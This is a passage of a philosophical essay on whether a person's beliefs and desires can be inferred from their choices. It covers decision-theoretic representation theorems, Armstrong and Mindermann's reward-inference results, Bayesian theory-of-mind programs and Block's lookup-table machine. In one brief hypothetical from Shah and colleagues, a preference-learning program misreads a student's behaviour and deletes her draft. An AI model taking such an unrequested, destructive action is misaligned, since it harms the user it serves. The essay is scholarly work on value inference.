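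P′ obeys the laws of probability. If two propositions cannot both be true, P for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate P values. The same holds for P × V, and therefore for P′, which is P + c(P × V). The sure thing has a value of 0, so its credence is still 1. Multiplying the two formulas gives P′ × V′ = P × V, so V′ is still the right weighted average. Finally, V′ ranks propositions in the same order as V.

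Let A be the proposition that Pia has passed her driving test. She has not opened the letter with the result. Here are three pairs that fit her preferences:

| c | Credence in A | Value of A | Value of not-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 | −2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | −2/3 |

In every row, A is better than the sure thing, which is better than not-A. The weighted average of the values of A and not-A is 0 in every row, as it should be. In the second row, for example, it is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.

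Combining the test with a coin toss that Pia does not care about does not help. The value of "I passed or the coin lands heads" is 1/3 in the first row and 2/7 in the second, so both rows rank it between passing and the sure thing. Varying c between −1 and 1 can give A any credence between 0 and 1. We therefore cannot even tell from Pia's preferences whether she thinks she is more likely to have passed than failed.

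Ramsey would have settled the matter by offering her gambles on the result, but Jeffrey's theory does not assume she has preferences about such gambles.

In the special case where there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for Pia, c has to be 0, because any other value would make 1 + cV(X) negative for some proposition X. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like this. Unlimited utilities lead to problems such as the St Petersburg paradox, where a gamble has infinite expected utility although hardly anyone would pay much for it. It would also be strange if people with more limited desires had no definite beliefs.

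### Zynda and other rules of choice

So far we have assumed that people maximise expected utility. In 2000 Lyle Zynda argued that the preferences in a representation theorem also fit other rules of choice, if we combine those rules with different degrees of belief.

Meacham and Weisberg give an example of such degrees of belief. We replace each credence p below 1 with

b = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

and replace certainty with infinity. A credence of 0 becomes −1, a credence of 0.5 becomes 0, and a credence of 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers break all the laws of probability, but they put propositions in the same order as before. Now imagine someone who has these degrees of belief and multiplies the utility of each outcome by 1 − 1/(b + 2) instead of by a credence. Since 1 − 1/(b + 2) is equal to p, this person makes exactly the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility with credences p.

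We may suspect that these are the same beliefs expressed in different numbers, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Zynda accepts this, and infers that a belief has only the features that all the fitting descriptions share. On this view, it can be true that Pia thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is *much* more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg object that we need facts about how much more likely someone thinks one thing is than another. Suppose you could win a prize by picking a true proposition. You would choose "2 + 2 = 4" over "George W. Bush is an alien" without needing to think, but you might take longer to choose between "George W. Bush is an alien" and "Dick Cheney is an alien". The natural explanation is that the difference in your confidence is large in the first case and small in the second. Without facts about the size of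 such differences, we also could not compare how confident two people are of the same thing.

The comparison with temperature is also inexact. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps equal steps equal, but in the example, the equal steps from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75 become steps of 2/3 and 2. Still, a functionalist need not worry much about Zynda's alternatives. If both descriptions assign the same causes and effects to the same states, they need not describe different beliefs, and we can keep the ordinary scale because it makes the rule of choice simpler. This reply doesn't work for Pia's driving test, where she expects to pass under one description and to fail under another.

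### Being represented and having attitudes

Even if a theorem picked out only one pair of beliefs and desires, that would not show that anyone actually has them. Meacham and Weisberg note that we can represent a cash machine as a bank clerk who never tires of work, although it isn't one. Easwaran (2014) agrees in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that the theorems give us no reason to think the probabilities we construct from an agent's preferences are the agent's real degrees of belief.

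In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns Holmes his old credences and utilities, because it derives them from his preferences alone.

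We could rule out such cases by assuming that people's attitudes always match the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg ask what kind of assumption this would be. If it is a claim about human psychology, there is a lot of evidence against it. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Experiments also show that people's preferences regularly violate transitivity and other axioms.

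A safer claim is that people come close to maximising expected utility, but psychologists have other theories that are just as general and predict people's choices better. We could also limit the claim to people who obey the axioms, but we know of no such people, so we have no evidence about how their minds work.

If we instead define "degree of belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns, then most people have neither, because they violate the axioms. Advice to maximise expected utility would also be pointless, since anyone who had degrees of belief and utilities in this sense would already be doing so.

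These are good objections to defining belief and desire by a representation theorem, but they are weaker against Lewis's definition. He thought we should identify a state by what it does in people generally, so he could agree that Holmes now has Moriarty's attitudes if Holmes is in the states that normally lead people to behave like Moriarty. Lewis's definition also doesn't require people to maximise expected utility exactly. If psychologists have a better theory, we could try using it in the Ramsey sentence instead.

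But a better theory of choice might not single out one pair of beliefs and desires. Prospect theory, for example, explains many of the choices that expected utility theory gets wrong. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, we can use it to derive a "decision weight" for each possibility from people's preferences, but it does not specify which degree of belief each weight corresponds to.

### Whether decision theory can support radical interpretation

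Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use these failures to argue against radical interpretation. They replace Lewis's Karl with a woman called Karla. They think Lewis and Davidson made radical interpretation look possible mainly by appealing to decision theory. The interpreter would infer Karla's preferences from her behaviour, then use a representation theorem to derive her credences and utilities.

For a representation theorem to single out one pair of beliefs and desires from Karla's choices, its axioms must be weak enough for ordinary people to satisfy but strong enough to leave only one pair. The interpreter must also be able to apply the theorem without already knowing what is in Karla's mind. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem meets all three conditions. Jeffrey's leaves too many pairs, and Savage's requires agents to have preferences about impossible acts. James Joyce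 supplements Jeffrey's theory with facts about which propositions the agent thinks more likely. This yields a single set of credences, but the interpreter cannot learn these facts from Karla's behaviour.

Richard Bradley instead gets a unique pair of beliefs and desires by adding preferences about conditionals. Karla might prefer learning that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine to learning that if there is beef there will be beer. We can offer her a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal a preference between the two conditionals.

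Davidson has a further problem, because he planned to use Jeffrey's theory to discover which sentences Karla holds true before working out what they mean. Suppose her preferences fit a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, but also fit the reverse. If she holds a sentence true when her credence is above 0.5, the interpreter cannot tell which of the two she holds true. The principle of charity will then favour different translations depending on which credences the interpreter picks.

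Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate how often we can reverse the order of Karla's credences. They claim that we can do so for almost any two logically independent propositions, provided that both credences are well above 0 and neither proposition has a value close to 0. Their example is "It will snow in London and I will have a successful career" and the same proposition about Copenhagen. But Jeffrey's transformation multiplies her credence in each proposition X by 1 + cV(X). If Karla does not care where it snows, the two propositions have the same value, so the transformation multiplies both credences by the same number and their order cannot change. The example works only if she prefers snow in one city to snow in the other. The objection is still serious because people often have to form beliefs about things they care about, as in the example of Pia's driving test.

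The best reply is that Lewis did not rely on these theorems. Elliott argues that Lewis always expected a person's choices to fit many systems of belief and desire, and so thought we needed limits on which systems a person could have. Elliott also argues that even Savage's and Ramsey's theorems don't threaten this view, because they assume a complete ranking of options, which the physical facts do not provide.

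The facts Lewis allows himself include what Karl does and what he would have done if he had seen and heard different things. These show at most which option Karl likes best on each occasion. To rank the other options, we would need to know what he would choose if he learned only that his favourite was unavailable, but nothing anyone sees or hears conveys exactly that information and no more.

Elliott concludes that choices do not determine even a person's preferences, let alone the beliefs and desires behind them. Considering what people would choose if they had different options does not solve the problem. Suppose Pia goes out for Thai food when she could also have danced like a chicken or sung in the street, and we want to know which of those two she prefers. If dancing and singing were her only options but her beliefs stayed the same, she would still believe she could go to the restaurant,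 so she would have no reason to dance or sing. If she learned that she could only dance or sing, she would have to change many of her beliefs about how the world works, and her choice would reflect her new beliefs rather than the ones we wanted to know about.

So Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are right that decision theory cannot support radical interpretation by itself, and a defender of Lewis can accept this. The remaining issue is whether adding charity is enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the interpreter cannot use charity before knowing Karla's evidence and earlier opinions. But Lewis can define these together with her other attitudes, and require that her earliest opinions be reasonable.

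If all Pia knows about her chances is that nine in ten of her instructor's pupils pass, charity is a reason to prefer the second row of the table to the third. But on many questions a wide range of opinions would be reasonable, and Elliott admits that Lewis gave little argument that such limits would be enough to single out one pair of beliefs and desires.

### Separating the belief from the desire

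Elliott also considers whether we could do better by treating a person's beliefs and desires as two separate states, each of which can occur without the other. Take three possible worlds that Karl's evidence and actions never distinguish. Here are three ways to assign credences and utilities to them:

| | Credences | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Second pair | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 7, 7, 5 |
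| Third pair | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 9, 6, 3 |

Each pair gives the three worlds together a credence of 0.6 and an average utility of 7, so Karl would act the same way whichever pair he had. For the first pair, the average is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7.

But other people may share Karl's beliefs without sharing his desires. Combining the first pair's credences with the second pair's utilities gives an average of 6, while the opposite combination gives 4.5. So the two assignments predict different results when one state changes and the other does not. This is an advantage of Lewis's approach, which gives belief and desire separate variables.

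It does not help with the third pair, which reverses the order of both the credences and the utilities in the first. Mixing these two pairs gives an average of 5 either way. If we reverse everyone's attitudes to these worlds in the same way, the predictions stay the same.

### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that people choose fairly well given their beliefs and desires. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we could infer without this assumption. They were interested in programs that learn what people want by observing them. Such programs usually assume that people choose the best action or make random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic.

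Their observer knows a person's whole *policy*, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation, so more observation would reveal nothing new. The observer tries to explain the policy with a *reward function* and a *planner*. A reward function represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner turns any reward function into a policy. It covers everything between wanting and acting, including good reasoning, bad habits and false beliefs, so the model has no separate variable for belief. A planner and a reward function fit a person if the planner turns that reward function into the person's policy.

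Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is. So if we know nothing about how rational people are, everything they do is compatible with their wanting anything at all.

This is unsurprising, since we can explain any evidence if we allow absurd enough hypotheses. Scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

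- The person wants nothing. The reward is 0 for every action, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for each action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for each action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

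The three explanations above are simple because each can be built from the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the policy. Adding a brief instruction to apply the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three explanations. Their programs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one, so no sensible explanation can be much simpler than they are.

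A similar problem arises if we reverse the rewards. Suppose we have found a sensible planner and reward function. We can multiply every reward by −1 and change the planner so that it first reverses the sign of any reward function and then proceeds as before. The two reversals cancel, so the policy stays the same. These changes take only a few extra instructions, so simplicity gives us almost no reason to prefer the view that people pursue what they want to the view that they consistently pursue the opposite.

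These results depend on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible explanation could have the shortest program of all, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that can briefly express the few operations they need. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation would be considerably more complex than the absurd ones, partly because it would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, people in one experiment would pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The problem with opposites does not depend on this conjecture.

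Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we cannot learn these from observation alone. People often agree about each other's desires and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions. Lewis would say that these are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. If a state always led people to avoid something, we would not call it a desire for that thing. This rules out interpreting people as hating everything they do, but it is less helpful with ordinary weakness of will. When someone who says she wants to give up smoking lights another cigarette, we cannot tell from the meaning of "desire" whether she is weak-willed or would rather smoke.

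### An agent and two boxes

We can see how belief, desire and planner combine in a simple case. There are two boxes, one of which contains gold, and an agent walks to the left one. Suppose that it wants either the gold or the empty box, that it is sure where the gold is, and that its planner is either sensible or perverse. A sensible planner takes the agent to the box it expects to contain what it wants, and a perverse one takes it to the other box. There are eight combinations, and four of them fit:

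| What the agent wants | Where it thinks the gold is | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The gold | Left | Sensible |
| The empty box | Right | Sensible |
| The gold | Right | Perverse |
| The empty box | Left | Perverse |

Changing any one entry in a row makes the agent go right, but the agent still goes left if we change any two. A third kind of planner always takes the agent left, so it fits every combination of desire and belief.

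The first two rows show the familiar problem about belief and desire, which remains even if we assume that the agent is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such a case at a poker table. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants his money and, judging by the cards, thinks she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and, judging by his confidence, thinks he will.

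Moving the gold and watching again rules out some explanations, but not all of them. Suppose we put the gold in the right-hand box while the agent is looking, and the agent goes right. This rules out a planner that always goes left. But the agent might still want the empty box and always believe the opposite of what it sees. We reject this explanation because we assume that agents usually believe what they see, and we can't infer that from the agent's movements alone.

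### Asking people what they expect

Economists face the same difficulty when they study real decisions. A student who leaves school at sixteen may think that a degree would hardly raise her wages, or she may expect a large rise but care more about earning money now. Economists have often dealt with this by assuming what people expect and then inferring what they want from their choices. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that it would be better to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. Economists could then use the answers to test or replace the usual assumptions.

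This is a sensible way to reduce underdetermination. If the student says there is a 90 per cent chance that a degree would double her wages, we have good reason to look for an explanation in her desires. But, as with Ramsey's gambles, we have to assume she understands the question and wants to answer it truthfully.

Asking the agent where the gold is also leaves its planner unknown. If the agent goes left and tells us that the gold is there, and we believe it, it may want the gold and have a sensible planner, want the empty box and have a perverse planner, or have a planner that always takes it left. Answering is also an action, so an agent that wanted to tell us the truth but had a perverse planner would name the wrong box.

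## What makes joint inference from behaviour possible

People work out what others think and want by watching them, and they must rely on some assumptions to do so. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists have tried to make these assumptions explicit by writing programs that infer beliefs and desires together. Every assumption in a program has to be written as a number or a rule, so we can see which assumptions separate the belief from the desire.

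### Bayes's rule and the two boxes

Most of these programs use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If g is a goal and b a belief, the rule is

P(g, b | acts) ∝ P(g, b) × P(acts | g, b),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the *prior*, which is how likely we thought this goal and belief were before we watched the agent. The second is the *likelihood*, which is how likely an agent with this goal and belief would be to act as this one did. We multiply the two for every pair of goal and belief, then divide each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

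We score each pair of belief and goal as a whole, so we do not have to identify either one first. But to assign the likelihoods, we must already know how beliefs and goals lead agents to act. So the rule may help with underdetermination, but we cannot learn the meaning of "belief" or "desire" from it.

Take the agent that faced two boxes, one of which contains gold, and walked to the left one. Suppose it has a sensible planner but carries out its plan only 90% of the time, and otherwise goes to the box it didn't plan to go to. We start with no opinion about what it wants or where it thinks the gold is.

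| What it wants | Where it thinks the gold is | Prior | Chance of going left | Probability after it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gold | Left | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The gold | Right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The empty box | Left | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The empty box | Right | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The probability that the agent wants the gold is still 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and so is the probability that it thinks the gold is on the left. We have learned only which beliefs go with which desires, just as we learned only the product of credence and dislike from the two commuters. If we see the agent go left a second time, the two likely pairs rise to about 0.49 each, but the probability of the desire and the probability of the belief both stay at 0.5.

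Now suppose we think we probably showed the agent the gold in the left-hand box, so our credence that it believes the gold is there is 0.95. The priors become 0.475, 0.025, 0.475 and 0.025, and after the agent goes left the four probabilities are 0.855, 0.005, 0.095 and 0.045. The probability that it wants the gold is then 0.86.

More generally, let q be our credence that it thinks the gold is on the left, and r the chance that it carries out its plan. If we start with no opinion about what it wants, the probability that it wants the gold after it goes left is

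qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

This is 0.5 whenever either q or r is 0.5. So we learn nothing about the desire unless we have some idea of both what the agent believes and how reliably it acts on its plans. Allowing a 1% chance that the planner is perverse lowers the probability only from 0.86 to 0.85, so we do not have to be certain that the planner is sensible. But if we think a perverse planner is as likely as a sensible one, the probability falls to 0.5.

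What the agent sees can also help when we know nothing about what it believed at first. Suppose it walks to the left-hand box, finds it empty and then walks to the right-hand one. If it believes what it sees, it now thinks the gold is on the right, so its second walk is good evidence that it wants the gold. That makes its first walk evidence that it originally thought the gold was on the left. With the same 90% reliability, the probabilities are 0.9 that it wants the gold and 0.82 that it started out with the false belief.

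The clause about dark clouds gave Pia's belief a different cause from her desire. Here too, beliefs respond to what the agent sees, while the calculation assumes that the agent's desires stay the same. The prior reflects the principle of charity, because an agent that has seen the gold in a box ought to believe it is there.

### The student and the food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used this kind of reasoning to model how people interpret agents who know everything relevant about their surroundings. They extended it to beliefs and desires together in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) reported the most detailed test in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

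In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) use the campus's two parking spaces, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.

Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck, which is not there. Walking takes effort, so he would not have passed the Korean truck unless he hoped for something better. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so that was not what he hoped for, which leaves the Mexican truck.

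To reproduce this reasoning, the model multiplies four probabilities:

- how likely it was that the student had these desires and earlier beliefs in this situation;
- how likely he was to see what he saw, given where he and the trucks were;
- how likely he was to go from his earlier beliefs to his later ones, given what he saw;
- how likely he was to act as he did, given his later beliefs and his desires.

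The second and third of these correspond to the clause about clouds, and the fourth to the clause about taking an umbrella.

The model makes the probability of an act proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where a larger β means a more reliable agent. If our agent's preferred box has a utility of 1 and the other 0, a β of about 2.2 makes it choose correctly 90% of the time. If the preferred box had a utility of 2, the agent would choose correctly almost 99% of the time. The rate of mistakes is therefore not fixed, and agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But doubling every utility and halving β leaves the probabilities the same, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent is careful and cares a little or is careless and cares a lot. Baker and colleagues chose the β that best fitted their participants' judgements.

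In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of 73 walks. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first thought was in the far space. The researchers compared the average ratings with four models, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation:

| Model | Match for desires | Match for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
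| The student always knows which trucks are there | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A rule about movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second row is the most relevant here. A model that left out false beliefs failed to predict people's judgements about beliefs, as we would expect, but it was also worse at predicting their judgements about desires. Without false beliefs, it could not explain why the student walked round the building for a truck that was not there.

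The last row gives the result for a simple rule, such as "he wants what he moves towards", with ten weights that the researchers fitted to the ratings. This rule predicted judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, so those judgements alone do not show that people reason about beliefs, desires and perception together.

A second experiment gives better evidence. In it, 176 people had to infer where three food carts were from a customer's path. They knew from the start that he preferred the Afghani cart to the Burmese one and the Burmese to the Colombian, and that either of his two favourites might be closed. In one case, he looked at the north cart, went to look at the west one, and returned to the north. People inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart was in the west, presumably closed. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with such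 judgements, compared with 0.61 for a rule about movement. The participants were therefore using desires they already knew to infer what the customer had seen.

In these experiments, two assumptions make it possible to choose between combinations of belief and desire that would explain the same behaviour. One is that the agent sees whatever is in his line of sight and revises his beliefs reasonably. The other is that he is nearly rational. The researchers produced 78 walks for the first experiment but left five out of the analysis because those walks did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. We therefore cannot tell from the results how people interpret someone whose behaviour makes little sense.

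### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) allowed for agents who are irrational in particular ways. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would wait 31 days for $110 rather than 30 days for $100. We can explain this by supposing that they divide the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. Tomorrow's $110 is then worth only 55 today, less than the 100 they could have now. But $110 in 31 days is worth about 3.4, while $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their minds and take the $100.

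Suppose Alice and Beth both think a vegetarian café is better for them than a doughnut shop, but find doughnuts hard to resist up close. Alice does not foresee this. She takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and stops to eat doughnuts instead. Beth knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

If Alice had simply wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. So her path suggests that she set out for the café and gave in to temptation. But she may not have known that the nearer branch was open, or may have preferred the one she went to. Beth's detour is also ambiguous. It passes a closed noodle shop, and she may have been going there because she thought it was open.

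The program assigns probabilities to combinations of an agent's utilities, beliefs, reliability and attitude to delay, including whether the agent foresees temptation. In one test, the agent chose doughnuts on two days out of three, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not allow for temptation concluded that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat her choice on the third day as a random mistake.

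Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the same behaviour. In the first experiment, the 120 participants had already seen the agent go to the café twice and knew that her beliefs were accurate. They rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the best explanation. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's, without knowing what either believed or wanted. Both the participants and the program favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. In the third, 50 people judged the agent who had chosen doughnuts twice, and 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is not clearly different from an even split, but it shows that many people do not infer that someone prefers whatever she chooses most often.

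This makes some progress on weakness of will. If the smoker who lights another cigarette also walks home the long way to avoid the tobacconist's, we have a reason to think she wants to give up, although she might take that route because she likes long walks. The method works because the program considers only a short list of ways to be irrational, so people whose bias is not on the list may be hard to interpret.

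We can learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour if we know the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent would move away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards was larger, so we learn nothing about the rewards from its choice. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so we can infer which one that is.

### Learning the planner

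Adding more biases to the list would help only if we knew which ones to add. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. But a program that wrongly attributed her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again.

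Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any behaviour and any set of desires, some planner would produce that behaviour from those desires, so the researchers needed further assumptions. They first assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar situations. This rules out planners that change arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not one that always pursues the opposite of what the agent wants. They therefore also tried assuming either that the agent is close to rational or that we already know what it wants in some of the tasks.

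Experimenters keep rats hungry before putting them in a maze so that they know the rats want food. Knowing what an agent wants in some tasks helps in the same way. If we know that our two-box agent wants the gold today, and we have shown it where the gold is, we can find out from its behaviour whether its planner is sensible. We can then use this to infer what it wants tomorrow, provided that its planner has not changed.

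The researchers tested this on simulated agents that moved around small grids, where some squares gave rewards and others gave penalties. Some agents were perfectly rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or subject to temptation, and half of them also acted with some randomness. The program watched the agents in 8,000 tasks, used a neural network to represent their planner, and inferred how good or bad each square was. The researchers then calculated how much of the available reward someone would get by acting on the program's conclusions. The averages were:

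| Assumption about the planner | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Rational with random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was not very good at planning. When the agent was perfectly rational, a program with an exact model of rational planning obtained 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the one that had learned from known rewards. But the exact program obtained less than 9% when the agent was rational apart from random mistakes.

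The last row matters most for underdetermination. With no starting point, the program learned almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted about 72% of a rational agent's moves, compared with 62% to 64% for the other learned planners. Its planner and rewards together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were wrong. So if we judge an interpretation only by how well it predicts behaviour, as Dennett suggests, we may prefer one that gets the agent's desires wrong.

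The agents in these tests were only simple programs, and an observer could often do well just by identifying the best square. Shah and colleagues also admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so we cannot always use what we learn about someone's planner in one setting to interpret them in another.

### From hand-built models to AutoToM

Before 2025, most programs of this kind worked only in settings that researchers had designed for them. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that inferred an agent's goal from a single picture. An agent standing next to a green key, for example, may want the blue gem behind a green door. The program had only a few possible goals to choose from and assumed that the agent knew the layout, so it did not have to infer the agent's beliefs as well.

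Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, inferred both belief and desire from behaviour. In their puzzles, a player searches boxes for keys to reach one of four gems. If the player walks away from box 3 and opens box 2, this is some evidence that the player believes box 3 is empty. If box 2 is empty and the player then walks back towards box 3, that explanation becomes less likely, and perhaps the player only thought box 2 was the better one to try first.

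To keep the calculation manageable, the program divides a player's credence into three equal parts and goes through every way to distribute them, of which there are only ten when a key could be in three places. It also assumes that a player who sees an empty box stops believing there is a key in it. The program's scores for sentences about the player's beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, but only 0.10 when the program assumed that the player already knew where the keys were. The researchers had fitted some of the program's settings to those ratings, including the level of credence that counts as belief, which they set at 0.75.

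For all these programs, somebody had to decide in advance which beliefs and goals were possible. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model for this instead. Given a story and a question about someone in it, the language model identifies what the person did, suggests a few possible beliefs or goals, and estimates how likely the person's behaviour would be under each. AutoToM then combines these estimates by Bayes's rule.

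AutoToM starts with as few mental states as possible and adds more if the answer is uncertain. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It first includes only what she might have seen and believed, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. It then adds her goal and her action. Since she wants a beautiful bouquet and has started to use these roses, she probably believes they are fresh.

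AutoToM decides what to add by giving each model the score

−H − cost,

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, and the cost increases with the number of mental states. An answer with a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of about 0.69. In our two-box case, knowing that the agent probably saw the gold on the left raised the probability that it wanted the gold to 0.86, which reduces the entropy to about 0.40. So AutoToM would have a reason to include what the agent saw.

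But this score depends on confidence, not on whether the answer is right. If the language model misread the story and rated it likely that the agent had seen the gold on the *right*, the probability that the agent wanted the gold would be 0.14. The entropy would again be 0.40, so the wrong answer would get the same score as the right one. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes suggests irrelevant beliefs or misjudges how likely an act is.

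AutoToM was still much more accurate than its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was alone. Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct and GPT-4o averaged 63.4%. With models that the researchers had specified by hand, the average was 82.7%. Like those models, AutoToM breaks the tie with a short list of beliefs and goals and with estimates of what people with those attitudes would probably do, but it gets both from a language model, which learned from what people have written. We can therefore expect the language model to share many of people's assumptions about one another, though nobody has written these down as rules.

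### Agreement with human judges

Most of these studies count a program as successful if it agrees with people. This is reasonable for Baker and colleagues, who wanted to explain how people interpret behaviour. But the student in their experiment was a triangle moving across a screen, along paths they had produced by combining different starting points, routes and obstacles. The triangle didn't want anything, so the participants' judgments about its desires couldn't be checked against the facts.

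Agreement like this is good evidence about common-sense psychology, so it bears on Lewis's definition. Lewis admitted that he had not tested his working hypothesis that our mental words get their meanings from a theory we all share. The food-truck experiments suggest that people use a theory in which perception changes beliefs, desires stay fairly constant, and beliefs and desires together cause actions. The experiments show that people apply something like this theory quite precisely, but not that it gives mental words their meanings.

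Agreement between a program and human judges is weaker evidence about what a real person believes and wants. If people and the program both assume too much rationality, they will make the same mistakes. Baker and colleagues themselves suggest that people may assume too much rationality outside simple settings, such as walking to get food, where we plan fairly well. They think this may be why experiments on human irrationality surprise us. Evans and colleagues called for ways to test programs without relying on human judgement.

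The stories used to test AutoToM have correct answers only because their writers decided what the characters believed. A program can get those answers right by making the assumptions the writers expected readers to make.

To check an inference about what an agent wants, we need another way of knowing what it wants. Shah and colleagues could say exactly how far their program's inferences were from the truth because they had chosen the simulated agents' rewards.

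## Whether internal states can decide between interpretations

Lewis identified beliefs and desires with inner states that have certain causes and effects. If he was right, two systems could behave identically in every situation and still differ in what they believe and want, or in whether they believe and want anything. We might then settle some of the questions that behaviour leaves open by examining the systems' inner states.

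### Block's table of conversations

The best-known example of such a pair comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the view that to be intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, is to be capable of replying sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view is harder to refute than a behaviourist definition of pain or desire. People can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something without any thoughts could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, so the objection of Chisholm and Geach does not apply.

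Block imagines programmers who list every conversation two people could type in an hour, provided the second person's replies are sensible. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the list. When we type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When we answer, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth.

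The machine converses for an hour as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are no evidence of his own brilliance.

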